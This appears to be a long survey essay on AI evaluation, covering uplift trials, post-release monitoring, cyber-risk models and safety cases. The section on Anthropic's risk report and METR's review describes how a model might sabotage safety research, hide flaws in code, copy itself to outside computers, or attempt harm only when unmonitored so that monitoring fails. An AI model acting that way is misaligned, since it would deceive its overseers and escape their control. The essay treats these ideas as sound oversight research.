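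MAI-DxO's lead over doctors depends on whether the doctors could use reference materials. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors without them got only 22% of the hard cases right. The system's success rate was 3.8 times theirs, but 2.3 times that of doctors who could look things up. Сизов (2026) adds in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the doctors worked alone, while specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult.

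This is a strong result for the AI alone. Because the system asks its own questions, it may also avoid some of the failures that Bean and colleagues saw, as a doctor's questions bring out symptoms a patient wouldn't think to mention. But the cases were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that they did not show what would happen to patients. A real patient may misunderstand a question or play down the pain.

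Doctors using the system might not reach 83% either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If the study measures how doctors and patients fare with and without the system, it could provide the evidence that the simulation can't.

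### Are trials too slow and too small?

Trials can be expensive. The laboratory study required about 22,600 hours of participants' time, most of it paid by the hour, and a fully equipped laboratory. But Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, which is far less than it costs to develop a model or run a chain of clinics. They also published their scenarios and data, so another team could repeat the trial with a new chatbot without recruiting seven doctors to write and check the cases. Reusing a design also makes the results easier to compare.

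Delay is harder to avoid. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published their paper in 2026. Hong and colleagues let participants switch to new models as they came out, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. This kept the trial realistic, but the results can't be attributed to any one model.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would use the results of past trials to estimate how uplift rises with each benchmark, then apply the formula to a new model. They would run another trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a danger threshold. This would save a lot of time if it worked, but there is little data to base the formula on yet. The nine earlier evaluations of harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues list used different tasks and scoring, and four don't give a sample size. In the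 medical trial, the models' exam scores hardly predicted how well users would do. Expert forecasts aren't a reliable substitute for trials either. Before the laboratory trial, biologists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share.

Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect that matters. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory trial was underpowered, because far fewer people finished than they had expected. With a success rate of 6.6% in the control group, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. But Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that would cause concern, and about 50 people per group would give a 95% chance of detecting that. The laboratory trial had more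 than 75 per group, and the confidence interval for the uplift ends at 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a fivefold uplift for novices like these using the models of mid-2025, though it can't rule out a doubling.

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines* would accept a new claim of cause and effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept 1 in 20, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. A regulator could reasonably use both standards, the stricter one when a company says its chatbot helps patients and the looser one when a trial suggests that a model helps people make weapons.

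*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this approach. After piloting a protocol on volunteers, its authors concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than aim for statistical power or formal tests. They argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions are valuable, and the transcripts in the medical trial explain more than its averages do. But companies do make yes-or-no decisions on this evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that uplift trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. A vivid account of eight people could easily lead to the wrong decision if those eight were unusual.

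### Unskilled users and dangerous tasks

Another objection is that trials measure how bad people are at using AI. In the laboratory trial, everyone first had four hours of training with language models, yet 40% of the participants given the models never uploaded an image to them. A determined attacker with months to practise might get much more out of the models, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

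The objection that trial participants are unskilled has little force for a public chatbot, since ordinary patients are unskilled too, but it is serious for dangerous uses. Testing the models alone helps to show how much of their ability users fail to draw on, though it doesn't set an upper limit, because people and models together sometimes do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest varying the training and tools that participants receive. If uplift rises steeply with practice, an average over beginners would understate the risk from experienced users.

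Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to plan an attack, and they can't risk a sick person's health to see whether a chatbot gives bad advice. Bean and colleagues used imaginary patients for this reason. For weapons, researchers use safer tasks that need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity and the knowledge they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Nobody can check whether the safe tasks predict uplift on the dangerous one without running the trial that everyone wants to avoid, so that prediction will always rest partly on judgement. Publishing the results also carries some danger, and Hong and colleagues had biosecurity and national security experts approve their paper before releasing it.

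In medicine, Bean and colleagues recommend starting with written scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only once people do well on those. The clinic chain could begin, at little cost, by giving a few hundred volunteers imaginary symptoms and checking whether those who use the chatbot choose the right care more often than a control group. None of the three chatbots in the 2024 trial would have passed this stage. If the chain's chatbot passed, the chain could try it with real patients while a nurse checked every answer, and let the nurse step back only if the patients did well.

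## Watching systems after release

Even a careful trial could miss serious harm from the clinic chain's chatbot. Suppose the chatbot gives one patient in 10,000 advice that puts them in hospital. A trial with 1,000 patients would have less than a 10% chance of including such a case (1 − 0.9999^1000). But if the chain offered the chatbot to a million patients, about 100 would end up in hospital. Other effects appear only after a trial has ended, or come from uses that nobody thought to test. Some researchers therefore think evaluation should continue after release, as it does for drugs and cars.

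*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from other industries: measure how products perform in real use, revise the measures as experience accumulates, and set up institutions to do the work.

### Lessons from vaccines and cars

In the United States, doctors, patients and manufacturers use a database called VAERS to report illnesses that follow vaccination. These reports helped researchers discover that Covid-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Health officials then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

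Car safety shows why measures need revising. Governments first blamed drivers and responded with driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. When accidents kept rising, they began to measure how well a car protected the people inside it, and European regulators later measured protection for pedestrians and cyclists too. A 1966 law created a US national agency to enforce safety standards, and by the early 1980s its monitoring had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres.

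Findings from real use can also improve pre-release tests. After reports to a US database showed that some medical devices failed more often for certain racial groups, health officials wrote new guidelines on who should take part in device trials. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that if monitoring showed that people often misunderstood and misapplied working code from an AI model, developers could start testing whether the code was easy to read as well as whether it ran.

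Nobody has a complete list of effects to look for when monitoring AI, because people use the same chatbot for homework, legal advice and comfort in grief. Vaccines are easier to monitor in this respect because doctors give them for a known purpose.

### How Clio analyses private conversations

Companies could look for such effects in their users' conversations, but there are far too many to read, and people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a stranger to see. Anthropic built a system called Clio that has language models do most of the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

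1. Clio records features of each conversation, such as its language, its length and what the user wanted. A model might summarise one request as "fix a payment error on a website", leaving out the name of the shop.
2. Clio converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description.
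4. Clio arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings such as web development.
5. Analysts explore the groups on an interactive map, which they can colour by features such as how often the model refused a request.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Models leave out private details when they summarise conversations and when they describe groups of conversations. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. However, the four layers don't mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from Clio's output.

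In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. The method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

Clio is most useful for finding things nobody was looking for. It grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which the company banned. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety filters wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

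In safety investigations like these, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Without these exceptions it would be hard to ban a spammer, but they mean that Clio's full privacy protections apply only to research on general usage.

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single extreme case of misuse. It also has no data on what people do after they close the app. With a similar tool, the clinic chain could learn that many patients ask about chest pain, but not how many of them later had a heart attack.

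### OpenAI's estimates of distress among users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

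For suicide, the share of users counts only people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. The percentages are small, but 0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people.

OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, having outside mental health experts review its definitions, and searching ChatGPT's traffic for matches. Rare conditions are hard to count this way. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The estimate would be 0.16%, more than twice the true share of 0.07%. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and warns that its figures may change substantially. It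 doesn't publish the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct for them.

Even perfectly accurate figures wouldn't show how ChatGPT affected these people. Some were surely suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have felt better afterwards.

OpenAI used the same guides to improve its model. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses in these areas by 65% to 80% in real traffic. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These results describe ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI did not report whether users fared better. The company also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, which is the kind of feedback Weidinger and colleagues want.

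The public learns about such records when a company decides to publish them. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been closely tracking personal and mental health uses for about a year. The estimates of distress came out that October. Companies have a commercial reason to keep usage data private, since it can reveal information about their customers to competitors. Without access to the logs, outsiders cannot check what companies do publish.

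### Incident reports without a denominator

Users, doctors and journalists can report harm directly to incident databases, so these databases don't depend on a company's logs. They are useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody expected, but they are a poor measure of how common a harm is.

Suppose a database contains 40 reports of dangerous medical advice from one chatbot and 10 from another. If the first has 100 million users and the second has 5 million, the second has five times as many reports per user. Health officials can divide the number of reports of an illness after vaccination by the number of doses given, then compare the result with how often the illness occurs without the vaccine. But people who study AI incidents rarely know how many people asked a chatbot for medical advice, or how many of them would have come to harm without it.

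Reporting is also uneven. A news story about one case may prompt people to report others, while a user whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged is unlikely to see anything to report. Medicine partly solves this by requiring manufacturers and health providers to report. A similar duty for AI companies would help with harms they can see, but many harms happen out of their sight, after the conversation ends.

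### An early warning from a ChatGPT forum

People also describe their experiences in public without meaning to report anything. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. Software found recurring themes without a preset list, and a language model then labelled the posts that fitted each one. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025.

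Both trends turned upwards around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weaker evidence about GPT-4o than it seems, because the method could place turning points only at the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. ChatGPT had also gained a memory feature the month before. Dai and colleagues don't claim to have shown that GPT-4o caused the change.

They also tested how soon someone watching the forum could have noticed. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, learns themes from the posts so far and raises an alert when a chosen theme becomes clearly more common, by a margin of more than 5%. The statistical tests limit the chance of a false alarm to 10%, however long the monitoring runs. On the old posts, PuLSE would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, four days after the Washington Post published an article on AI therapy. Wide public debate began nearly six months later, when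 OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

The researchers also knew in hindsight that therapy was a theme worth watching. An alert about users' gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at a similar time, and few people would have seen it as a warning. When PuLSE used only the themes it had learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, it never raised the therapy alert.

The forum also isn't representative, because Reddit users tend to be young, male and educated, and people post about what seems new or upsetting. Posts about programming, for example, became less common, probably because using ChatGPT to write code had become routine.

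But the forum did show clearly that a fairly rare use of ChatGPT mattered a great deal to some of the people who relied on it, which usage figures would miss. OpenAI's own researchers classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about companionship or social and emotional issues. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, at least 30% of the forum posts complaining about the change (406 of 1,332) involved emotional support or attachment.

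### Are heavy users lonelier because of the chatbot?

Researchers can survey people about their lives. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, researchers from OpenAI and MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use it daily. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

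If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, but lonely people may also turn to it because they have nobody else to talk to. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 80 of them become heavy users, along with 160 of the other 800. A third of the heavy users would then be lonely, compared with 16% of everyone else, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A bereavement could also increase both loneliness and use.

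The month-long study included a randomised trial of product features, in which voice mode made no difference. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so the result for heavy users is only an association. A better test would be to ask a random half of heavy users to cut down for several months, then compare their loneliness with that of the other half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that research has found both psychological harm and possible therapeutic benefits from AI, but the studies are small and few follow people for long.

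### Testing chatbots' answers to voters

Outsiders can also test a released system themselves. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026) asked six chatbots about voting in ten states. For each state they asked 15 ordinary questions, about topics such as registration and postal votes, and five containing false or misleading claims. They asked every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers, and checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources.

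In English, 29% of the six chatbots' answers to ordinary questions were flawed. About 16% left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day twice. GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark did so 61% to 66% of the time. Across all six, 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish. The chatbots handled false claims much better, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time.

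Each chatbot answered only 150 ordinary questions in English, once each, so the four lower scores have margins of error of about 8 points and their order means little. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where mistakes were more likely. They tested every model except Muse Spark through a developer interface, which may lack the election safeguards in the apps that voters use.

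Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Its *Election safeguards update* reports that the model searched the web for 95% of them, and concludes that users consistently reach up-to-date information. De la Fuente and colleagues also turned on web search, but only 64% of the same model's answers in their test were accurate and complete. The two tests used different questions, but the results show that a model can search the web and still give a voter a poor answer.

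Another outside test had worse results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) includes Anthropic's reply that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The request for data is reasonable because a company can't fix or dispute errors it hasn't seen. De la Fuente and colleagues offer their full results to researchers who ask.

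Released products can also change while someone is testing them. During the study described in States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search replaced some of its written summaries with lists of links, so an error rate from the first half would have been out of date by the end.

None of these tests shows whether a chatbot kept anyone from casting a valid vote. To find out, researchers would have to ask voters what they had read and compare their answers with records of rejected ballots and missed deadlines.

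### People who don't use AI

Incident databases can miss people who never use a chatbot, just as company logs do. A patient without a smartphone who waits an hour on a clinic chain's telephone line may not know that AI had anything to do with the delay, so she wouldn't report it. Companies can match their usage data to occupations, but this shows which tasks people use AI for, not what happens to workers who don't use it.

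The clinic chain could learn more from its own records by introducing the chatbot at a few clinics at a time, in random order, and comparing waiting times and hospital admissions at clinics with and without it. The comparison would cover all patients, including those without a smartphone.

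## Building risk models from evaluation results

Monitoring can detect a harm only after it has begun. A company deciding whether to release a model that could help with hacking needs an estimate of the harm beforehand, and a test score doesn't provide one. A model that solves 60% of the hacking puzzles in a test might cause enormous damage or almost none, depending on who uses it, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much each success harms the victims.

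Some researchers therefore think a score should inform a decision only through a risk model, an explicit chain of steps from a system's properties to a harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. Most AI companies use simpler rules, under which a high enough score on a dangerous ability triggers extra safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that these rules never measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. The team, led from the nonprofit SaferAI, calculates risk from four factors:

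Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per success

### An invented example

Imagine that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to defraud companies, and that 2% succeed, at a loss of $1 million each. The expected loss is $20 million a year. An AI model then raises the success rate to 3%, which adds $10 million:

1,000 × (0.03 − 0.02) × $1 million = $10 million

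A benchmark or an uplift trial could help estimate the rise from 2% to 3%, but neither would measure how many attempts criminals make. If that number could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the added loss could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. Uncertainty about the success rate matters much less. If the rise were between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, 1,000 attempts would add between $5 million and $15 million in losses. The companies would learn more by counting attempted frauds than by paying for a better benchmark.

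AI could also change the number of attempts. If it let the criminals approach twice as many companies, 2,000 attempts at a 3% success rate would cost $60 million, and AI's contribution would be $40 million. An evaluator who measured only the success rate would miss three-quarters of that contribution.

### From a scenario to a simulation

Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, using a general method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They began by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The attackers fell into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states. They then dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists sabotaging critical infrastructure, and those in which they expected AI to make little difference. In one of the nine remaining scenarios, moderately skilled criminals break into a small company through software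 exposed to the internet, steal its data, lock its files and demand a ransom.

To divide each attack into steps, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 kinds of goal that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. They kept a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. Because the attacker has to succeed at every remaining step, the probabilities multiply:

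P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Small improvements at each step of an attack compound. An attacker with a 70% chance at each of five steps completes all five 17% of the time, and one with an 80% chance at each does so 33% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities is a simplification, since it ignores partial successes, such as stealing only some of the data.

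The researchers then estimated each number for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They used police and government reports, security companies' figures and past cases, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. A cybersecurity expert checked each model.

Next they needed test results that could indicate how much a given AI system would change these numbers. They considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because the questions were multiple-choice or a language model did the grading. They used Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles. It measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real security flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although several of the scenarios depend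 on it.

The researchers relied on expert estimates because no formula converts a Cybench score into a number of ransomware attacks. For each factor, each expert considered an AI system that could solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty, and gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts did this alone, discussed their answers and then estimated again. The ransomware model required 50 such estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

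Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Many runs together gave a range of possible annual losses. Using one expert per run keeps related estimates together, since someone who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage.

The ranges affect the average as well as the uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a distribution with this average:

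Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In the fraud example, with limits of 100 and 10,000 and a most likely value of 1,000, the average is 2,350 attempts. The expected added loss is then $23.5 million, more than double the figure based on the most likely value alone.

### What the experts estimated

An earlier pilot by the same research group shows how one step works. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, considered a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large American company, and asked how likely it was to create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% if the group did not use AI. In a two-hour workshop, cybersecurity experts looked at five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and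 a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI system could solve.

The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that had saturated Cybench. If nothing else in the chain changed, the expected loss would rise by 20% to 40% under the first estimate and by 60% to 160% under the second. The second range became more relevant during 2025, because the best models went from solving about 20% of Cybench to about 60%.

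These figures come from very few people. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts had only 15 minutes for each puzzle, and they disagreed widely.

The nine experts who made estimates for the full ransomware model had more time, but they still disagreed, much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the puzzles got harder, so the model's estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. One expert's figure was only a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that estimate. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average, as people might if they knew that their colleagues disagreed. The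 correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.80 between experts. Some experts were apparently overconfident, though the group's average could also be wrong.

Nine models need thousands of estimates, so for the other eight the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. They compared its answers with those of the human experts on the ransomware model. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors increased the difference, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. For example, if one person's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of a colleague's, their estimate of total loss will be one-eighth as large.

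In seven of the nine models, the AI available in autumn 2025 raised the estimated loss. All four factors contributed to the increases, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their caution is sensible because replacing the human experts with a language model can change a result tenfold.

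### How a safety case differs from a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A clinic chain might argue that its chatbot is safe enough to advise adults with minor symptoms if a nurse reads every answer. The chain would have to show that the chatbot usually recognises the signs of a heart attack, that nurses notice when it doesn't, and that they can reach the patient in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a trial or staffing records.

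A risk estimate for the same chatbot might be 20 extra hospital admissions per million patients, which doesn't settle whether that risk is acceptable. A safety case has to defend an answer to that question. If nobody knows how quickly nurses respond, the risk estimate gets a wider range, but the safety case is incomplete, and the chain shouldn't launch the chatbot until the case is complete. If managers later dismiss the nurses, the safety case fails even though the model and its test scores haven't changed.

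A safety case can include risk estimates, and Murray and colleagues cite research that uses benchmarks and expert judgement as evidence for individual steps.

Anthropic has published several reports that resemble safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. They rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

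Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight routes to catastrophe, including a model that sabotages safety research, hides flaws in code to help later models, or copies itself to outside computers. It then defends eight claims. Many of them depend on the first, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to evade the company's oversight). Anthropic hasn't observed severe, widespread misalignment in its models, but that is reassuring only if the company would have noticed such misalignment.

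Part of the argument is that a misaligned model would probably try something harmful more than once, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt in time. If monitoring caught 30% of attempts (an invented figure), each independently of the others, it would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.7^10). But a model that could tell when it wasn't being monitored might make all ten attempts then, and the chance of catching it would fall towards zero.

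### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe in these ways. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

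They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These conclusions are compatible, just as a person can think that a bridge will probably hold and still reject the engineer's calculations. But METR's reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, each more capable model will need a new argument, and keeping the risk low will depend more on safeguards.

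The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions during the company's checks. METR had also found the reasoning insufficient before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, says the reviewers did not think that section "adequately supports its conclusion".

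A safety case can also fail because a safeguard isn't working as described. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous use, then raised its rating of one risk from chemical and biological weapons. A safety case can leave out a whole category of harm, too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the report's core threats don't include cyberattacks, although SaferAI has built its most detailed models for that danger.

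### Do expert guesses give false precision?

Critics of risk models worry that multiplying ten guesses produces a figure that looks like a measurement. The data behind the guesses are often poor. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that many organisations don't disclose attacks, so little is known about the rare ones that cause the greatest losses. An attack on one company can also spread to others, and attackers adapt to new defences, which quickly makes models based on past data obsolete. A minister's briefing may include a figure such as $10 million but leave out the range around it.

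Forecasters' errors on AI evaluations are another reason for caution. Forecasts for the novices with language models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were about five times too high. Other forecasts have underestimated AI, including Epoch AI's for FrontierMath Tier 4 and Cotra's for METR's time horizons.

In these cases, people underestimated what models could do alone and overestimated how well novices would do with their help. SaferAI's experts had to judge how much a model of a given ability would help a human attacker, which is closer to the question about novices, so they may have overestimated the effect too. But three cases can't establish a general rule, and a ransomware gang has far more experience than the laboratory's volunteers. An AI agent may also be able to carry out some steps of an attack without human help.

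Defenders of risk models reply that every decision about a dangerous model already depends on guesses like these. A company that adds safeguards when a model solves half of Cybench, but not when it solves a third, has implicitly judged that the extra harm becomes serious somewhere in between. But it hasn't stated how many attackers it expects or what damage they would do. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used expert estimates for the risks of power plants, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their pilot study that many AI risks have no precedent.

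The reply gives a good reason to write the guesses down, but it doesn't make the total accurate. A rough model can still help with a decision if the people using it ask which uncertainties could change their choice. In the fraud example, AI adds $10,000 to the expected loss for each attempt. If a security measure costs $5 million a year and removes all of that added loss, it pays for itself once there are more than 500 attempts a year. A survey might be enough to show whether the number is above 500, and the companies don't need to know whether it is 2,000 or 9,000.

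Using the total as a legal limit would be much harder to justify. Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually define acceptable risk in terms of expected harm. With current methods, a company could get under such a limit by choosing more optimistic experts, and a regulator would have little data to prove the experts wrong. Comparing experts' earlier estimates with later outcomes, such as insurance claims, would show which experts deserve more weight.

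### Acting before the evidence is clear

For some risks, good data will arrive only after people have been hurt. This is the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues discuss, and risk models can at least show how much certainty a decision requires. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and p is the probability that the loss would otherwise occur, then acting makes sense on average when:

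p > C / L

A precaution that costs $5 million and would prevent a $100 million loss is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 5%. An official who waits to be 95% sure of the loss is treating the precaution as if it cost $95 million.

People can use the same formula to justify almost anything by imagining a large enough loss, so a claim of catastrophe needs to include a plausible chain of steps leading to it. The downsides of acting also have to include the benefits that people lose. For example, restricting a model that is good at hacking may also keep it from people who would use it to find and fix security flaws.

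Companies try to deal with the dilemma by setting thresholds meant to give warning while the risk is still low. This works only if someone notices when a model crosses one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger that AI could speed up AI research more than people can manage. METR had extensive access to unpublished data and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

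Uncertainty about a threshold is easier to tolerate when the response is easy to carry out and reverse. A company unsure about a new model can first offer it to a few hundred vetted customers and widen access if the danger turns out to be small, but it can't recall model weights once it has let anyone download them.

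## Do higher scores lead to more finished work?

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as state-of-the-art on nearly all the benchmarks it tested. A software company choosing a model wants to know whether a higher score means its programmers will finish more work. Some researchers think it does, if the test resembles real work closely enough. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue that adoption and economic growth statistics show a technology's effects late, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread. A realistic test can measure models' abilities before many firms use them.

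Others think score gains often change nothing for users. *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, by Chowdhury and Kumar, describes Devin, a coding agent that did well on the programming test SWE-bench but got stuck in slow, error-prone loops when people gave it complex problems. Chowdhury and Kumar call such stories the norm. But a few anecdotes about older systems can't show how common the problem is, and both run organisations that evaluate AI products. A better test would be to compare the work the same people finish with higher-scoring and lower-scoring models.

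### Two tests made from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval covers nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy. Within them, Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations with high total wages whose work is mostly done on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, though the style sometimes revealed it. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

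GDPval's tasks come with full instructions, unlike much office work. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also leaves out physical work, work that depends on talking to other people, and tasks that require a company's own software.

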